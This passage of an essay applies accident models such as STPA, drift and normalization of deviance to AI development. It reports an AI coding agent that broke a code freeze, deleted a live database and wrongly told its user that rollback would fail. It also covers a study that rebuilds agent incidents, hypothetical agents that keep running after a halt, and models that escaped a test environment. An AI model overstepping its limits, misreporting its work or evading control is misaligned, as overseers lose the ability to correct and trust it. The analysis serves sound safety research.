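| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The team halts the agent after it has already sent stolen passwords to an outside server. |
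| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The team lifts the halt before finding the fault, and the agent resumes its attack. |

The last type applies only to actions that have a duration. If the halt is a single command instead of a continuing block, the analysts would treat "restart" as a separate command given too early.

The hospital example does not fit the hazard from the first step, attacks on outsiders. According to Leveson and Thomas, this suggests that the analysts missed a hazard, such as customers losing access to vital records, and should go back and add it. A checklist limited to ways of stopping a dangerous agent might never have included that hazard.

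In the fourth step, the analysts might find that the engineer on duty could mistake the attack for an authorised test, leaving the team with a wrong model of the process. The monitoring software might miss the attack, or the team might need a manager's permission at three in the morning. The team could also give the order correctly and stop the main servers while copies of the agent kept running elsewhere. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow from a controller to a process does not mean that the process will obey, and it is sensible not to assume that an AI agent will.

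Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but analysts can still overlook circumstances within a category. STPA considers the worst case, so it produces a list of things to prevent without estimating how likely they are. Leveson and Thomas also claim in the handbook that, in each of many comparisons, STPA found everything older methods found and more, at much lower cost. This claim needs independent evidence, since Leveson created the method and the handbook mostly omits references. Several researchers have since tried STPA on AI systems.

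### Small savings

A control structure that works today may not work in five years. Jens Rasmussen, whose ideas Leveson built on, argued that organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to migrate toward the boundary of safe behaviour. His risk management framework has six levels: government, regulators, the company, its managers, front-line workers and the work itself. Investigators can map the people and conditions that contributed to an accident onto these levels in a diagram called an AcciMap, so that the explanation covers more than the final mistake.

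At the Bhopal plant, the company eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce, among other savings. These savings made the plant dangerous only in combination. A similar leak had occurred the year before without the same consequences. Rasmussen considered such migration systematic. People look for cheaper and easier ways to work and keep the ones that seem to do no harm, so managers should be able to predict the direction of migration and resist it.

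Sidney Dekker calls the process drift into failure, and Hendrycks calls the series of small steps "decrementalism". Suppose an AI company spends 20 days testing a model and shortens the tests by 10% for each new release. The first cut saves two days and later ones save less, so none of them looks reckless. After ten releases, the company spends only about seven days on testing, although nobody decided to cut it by two thirds.

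Dulac and colleagues describe how this kind of pressure reinforced itself before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more. Safety work caused delays, so it lost priority. Because accidents usually take a while to happen, reducing safety work seemed harmless, which encouraged further reductions. Among other remedies, they suggest that an outside body enforce safety standards so that schedule pressure cannot weaken them.

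### From drift to catastrophe

Hendrycks concludes from these models that AI could lead to catastrophe through an accumulation of lesser problems rather than one dramatic failure. The textbook names six systemic factors that influence the risk. Regulation and social pressure can push organisations toward safety. Technosolutionism, the habit of trying to fix problems with technology alone, can make them neglect everything around the technology. Competitive pressure encourages them to cut corners, especially if a less careful rival is moving faster. Safety costs discourage precautions because, for example, research into how a model works uses staff and computing power that could have made the model more capable, and may delay its release. Safety culture is how seriously people in the organisation take safety and whether their actions reflect it.

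The textbook's main scenario combines several of these. Competition turns into a race between AI developers. One company cuts spending on information security, and a powerful model leaks. A malicious person then uses it to release a deadly pathogen. Hendrycks stresses that the race contributed indirectly, by making malicious use more likely, rather than directly, for example by bringing an unsafe product to market. A war could have a similar effect if governments rushed to give AI systems more power and focused less on safety.

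The scenario is an odd example to use in support of systemic models, because it is a chain of events. The race leads to savings, the savings lead to a leak, and the leak leads to misuse. Better information security would break the chain, just as removing a domino does in Heinrich's model.

Hendrycks would presumably answer that a race opens many other routes to disaster, and that nobody can find and block them all. The textbook concludes that broad interventions, including social and political measures, may be more effective than measures aimed only at existential risks. For example, if ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 1% chance of occurring, the total risk is about 9.6%. Blocking one route completely reduces the total to 8.6%, while easing competition enough to make every route a fifth less likely reduces it to 7.7%, so the broad measure reduces risk more. But if one route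 accounts for most of the risk and security staff know how to block it, the narrow measure is better.

Nobody knows how much easing competition would reduce the risk, if at all. Hendrycks compares diffuse causes to climate change, which makes disasters such as floods and wildfires more frequent even though no particular emission can be shown to have caused a particular disaster. The comparison is useful, but it makes the effect of competition seem easier to measure than it is. Climate scientists have long records of weather disasters, whereas there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the effect of competition. Researchers can study smaller incidents instead, provided that the same factors cause both.

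### When nothing goes wrong

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that drift is already a danger at AI companies. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Eventually those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe, when the burden of proof should have been on those who wanted to go ahead.

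Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and look for the same ones in AI development:

- **Production pressure.** Companies compete with each other, and the United States competes with China, so safety work that might delay a release looks like an obstacle.
- **False assurance from success.** Each model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
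- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately, so a warning may not reach anyone with the power to act on it.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** AI companies largely write and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator.

These mechanisms can operate even when everyone follows the rules, so Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules would be enough. They recommend giving safety staff the authority to stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want each stage of a release to require new evidence of safety. Otherwise, the release might continue by default until someone finds a problem.

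The argument is plausible, but all three of its main cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also admit that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and that "consistency is not proof". A company that revises its safety policy might be drifting, or it might have learned that an old rule was useless.

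One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to compare the dates and direction of policy changes with outside events. A drifting company would be expected to loosen its rules in response to competitors, while a learning company would be expected to change them in response to new safety findings. This would at least make it possible to find evidence against the theory of drift. The test would be difficult to run, however, because leading AI companies release models so often that almost any policy change will come soon after a competitor's launch.

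## Testing the contrast on AI systems and reported incidents

### One deletion, two explanations

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was trying "vibe coding", in which a user describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had put the project under a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission. The agent still wiped the records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually.

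In a chain-of-events account, Lemkin ordered a freeze, a database query came back empty, the agent ran its commands and the data disappeared. The root cause is then the agent's disobedience, and the remedy is a more obedient agent. This explanation is reasonable, since SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and an agent that heeded them would have left the data alone. But the link between the empty query and the commands is doubtful, because the claim that the agent "panicked" comes from the agent itself, which was wrong about the rollback.

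An investigator using STAMP would start from the safety constraint, which is that nothing may alter live data without a person's approval, and ask what enforced it. SaaStr's account suggests that nothing did:

- The agent's development work and the live application shared one database. SaaStr had never imagined this, so the people in charge had a wrong model of the process before the agent did anything.
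- The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. Replit's platform could not enforce it, and no confirmation step stood between the agent and the data.
- The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could have corrected its claim about the rollback.
- Lemkin could not discuss plans with the agent in a mode that left the code and data untouched.

Replit's fixes mostly followed this second explanation. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company separated the development and production databases, improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy. SaaStr still complains that a planning-only mode does not truly enforce a freeze.

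The STAMP explanation benefits from hindsight here, because once one database has been lost, it is obvious that the two should have been separate. A fairer test would change the environment and the agent separately and compare the results.

### Rebuilding the incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, ran a test of this kind on 96 reported incidents. Their framework, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to collect reports, identify the cause that each report blames and rebuild the incident offline. Nearly every replication has a matched control, which keeps the task but removes the blamed hazard. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the files, databases or accounts to decide whether harm occurred. For each model, the researchers estimate

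Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed),

where they set the hazard themselves rather than observing it.

In the Replit replication, a user reports a broken search function in an application under a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table in a database shared with the live site, so an agent wipes 1,206 records if it runs the tests to check its repair. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The replication is a reconstruction, however, and SaaStr describes an agent that ran destructive commands after an empty query, which sounds less innocent than running a test suite.

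Across all 108 replications, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of control sessions. The low control rate was expected, because before testing the models, Wang and colleagues had run a deliberately reckless script through each control to check that it could not cause the harm. They also ran a careful script through the version with the hazard to check that harm was avoidable. The design therefore made both the hazard and the agent's decision necessary for harm, so the controls alone cannot show which matters more. A fault tree would place both causes under an AND gate.

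Wang and colleagues also report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications. The five current models account for only 57 of the 108, or 53%. The rest came from older or weaker models, or from replications that the researchers revised, for example by allowing the agent more turns.

### Environment or model?

Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between root causes explained 18% and differences between models explained 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task. This conclusion supports Hendrycks's advice to change the conditions around an accident, but the percentages depend heavily on which incidents and models the researchers chose.

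Suppose that model A causes harm in 0% of runs of one incident and 80% of runs of another, while model B does so in 20% and 100%. Differences between the incidents then explain 94% of the variance, and differences between the models explain 6%. If the rates for the second incident were instead 20% for model A and 40% for model B, each share would be 50%, even though model B's rate would still be 20 percentage points higher than model A's in each incident.

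Wang and colleagues drew their incidents from 38 combinations of setting and root cause, and the results varied widely. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. The choice of model explained little of the variance, which is unsurprising because all five were fairly recent. Still, the worst model caused harm almost twice as often as the best.

The difference is clearer with older models. In 23 of the 51 replications where none of the five main models caused harm, an older or weaker model did so in the same environment. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, repeated a mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency. On the 63 comparable replications, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models. Its 95% confidence interval is 9% to 18%, so it may not be better than the best of them. But it avoided five mistakes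 that at least four of the earlier models made.

The Replit replication also shows how much the outcome can depend on the model. GPT-5.6-luna wiped no records in 60 repeated sessions, even though the database was shared. When Wang and colleagues ran the same task in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding products, the agents asked for permission. In the eight replications of incidents where an agent had broken an explicit rule, the two GPT models caused no harm, while the other three caused harm in 23% to 30% of sessions. These results support fairly well the simple explanation that the agent should have obeyed.

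A defender of the systemic explanation can reply that finding no harm in 60 sessions is compatible with a true harm rate of about 6%, which would be far too high for a product with many users. Separate databases protect the data whichever model the company installs next.

### Orders and warnings

STAMP treats accidents as problems of control and feedback, which suggests that telling an agent about a hazard might work better than repeating an order. Wang and colleagues tested several such changes on the replications each model had repeated most often, most of which involved no attacker.

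| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A note states the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| A note states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| A safe method exists, but the task does not mention it | 67% to 100% |
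| The task names the safe method | 17% to 60% |

Some changes applied only to replications with a suitable rule or safe method, so small differences between rows mean little. But the warning about consequences worked better than the neutral note for every model. In the Replit replication, the warning was that the tests would drop the production database.

To find out why sessions went wrong, the researchers took the first harmful step in 208 of them and had the same model choose that step again five times, both with the context unchanged and with one edit at a time. In 118 sessions, at least one edit removed much of the harm. The most common causes were that the agent had been asked to take the harmful step (63 sessions) and that it never saw the hazard (53 sessions). Some sessions had both causes.

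Feedback did not always help. In 42 sessions, the model saw the hazard and acted anyway, and no edit made enough difference, not even a warning immediately before the step. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of these sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna for none. Such cases need a better model or a barrier the model cannot ignore. When a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, none of the five models caused harm. However, GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks with this requirement, while the other four models completed most of theirs.

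This is good evidence for examining an agent's surroundings, but it tests only a small part of the systemic view. The replications have no managers, budgets or competitors, and each control removes one specific hazard, so they cannot show whether commercial pressure made the hazard more likely. The incidents also come from public reports, so they overrepresent the kinds of incidents that people write about.

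### Does STPA find what other methods miss?

ROGUE-AI starts from accidents that have already happened, whereas STPA is meant to find hazards before accidents happen. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to make a service more reliable. They found defects whose discovery at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

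That is a good result for a small amount of work, but it does not show that STPA is better than the alternatives. Two engineers who spent five months on a fault tree might also have found some of the defects. To separate the effect of the method from that of the effort, equally experienced teams would have to analyse the same system for the same amount of time using different methods. They would also need to count false alarms, because a longer list is not necessarily more useful.

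Mylius applied STPA to an untrusted AI agent working inside an AI company and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Unstructured analysis is a weak baseline, though, and improving on it does not show that STPA is better than fault trees or bow ties, which are also structured.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general framework. It links characteristics of AI to the ways each part of a control loop can fail, including the controller's decision rules, its model of the process, the sensors and the delays. Barrett and colleagues turn these links into prompts for analysts and demonstrate them on the example of an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The example can show that the prompts lead to plausible causes, but not that an older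 method would have missed them.

The framework covers a simple control loop while the system is in operation. Barrett and colleagues have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training or systems without a single controller. They do not try to solve alignment, and they leave open whether the approach could work for artificial general intelligence. These exclusions include many of the loss-of-control cases that worry people most.

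A more basic difficulty is that much of a trained model's behaviour has no specification. Engineers write down what conventional software must do, so an analyst can compare the requirements with the safety constraints, as in the case of the English chemical reactor. With a trained model, an analyst can write that an agent must ask before it changes live data, but cannot inspect the model's code to see whether it will. Barrett and colleagues argue that older methods struggle with AI because it can learn, adapt and develop new capabilities, but those traits make STPA harder as well.

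This objection does not rule out STPA, because the method has always included human controllers, whose decision rules nobody wrote either. Analysts can assume that the model will sometimes give an unsafe command and design the rest of the system accordingly. But they have long experience of how people make mistakes, while a model's mistakes can change with each release. A control diagram could have revealed the shared database at Replit, but it took testing to find that GPT-5.6-luna would leave the data alone in all 60 sessions.

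In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue for paying less attention to the model, because AI safety is as much a social and organisational matter as safety in older industries, whatever technology is involved. Benchmarks, alignment and guardrails mostly concern components, and good results on them do not establish that the whole system is safe. Kroll and colleagues cite an earlier work by Hendrycks (2021) as an example of the mistaken belief that AI requires entirely new ideas about safety. If that criticism was fair, it hardly applies to the chapter on accident models in Hendrycks's later textbook, which borrows from the tradition they recommend.

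One of their examples is a healthcare model that identified patients who needed extra care, using the cost of past treatment as a proxy for the severity of illness. Because of inequalities in the United States, Black patients spent less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but had not noticed that their proxy introduced it. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have had the same problem, so this is a clearer case than Replit of harm without a broken component. Better benchmark scores would not have helped unless the benchmark measured something other than cost.

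Kroll and colleagues accept that properties of the model are necessary for responsible design. The ROGUE-AI results suggest that these properties deserve more weight than this implies, since some mistakes disappeared when only the model changed.

### What the EU asks companies to report

Companies now have to explain some AI accidents to regulators, and the reporting requirements can influence what they look for. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the vocabulary of event chains. Under the final text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories must report "the chain of events" that led directly or indirectly to a serious incident and provide "a root cause analysis".

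The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must include the chain of events. The root cause analysis can follow, and the final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

A company could still give a systemic explanation under these headings. The code allows for indirect causes and covers failed safeguards and patterns such as near misses. But the root cause analysis focuses on the model's outputs and "the factors that contributed to their generation". In a case like Replit's, the shared database made the agent's command destructive but did not cause the agent to produce it. A company that read the wording narrowly could explain the command and barely mention the database. The list also does not specifically include deadlines, staffing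 or management decisions.

Other parts of the code deal with organisations at length. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the code's suggested signs of one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. One way to meet the code's rules on responsibility is to appoint an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. These provisions address the pressures behind drift, but the list of information for incident reports does not include whether they worked.

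The EU AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that future incidents may fall outside it.

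Near misses are another gap. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already occurred. Under the code, a company may have to update its general risk report on a model after a near miss, but incident reports cover near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident. They note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A company that discovered a shared production database before an agent wiped it would have no serious incident to report, although the hazard would be the same.
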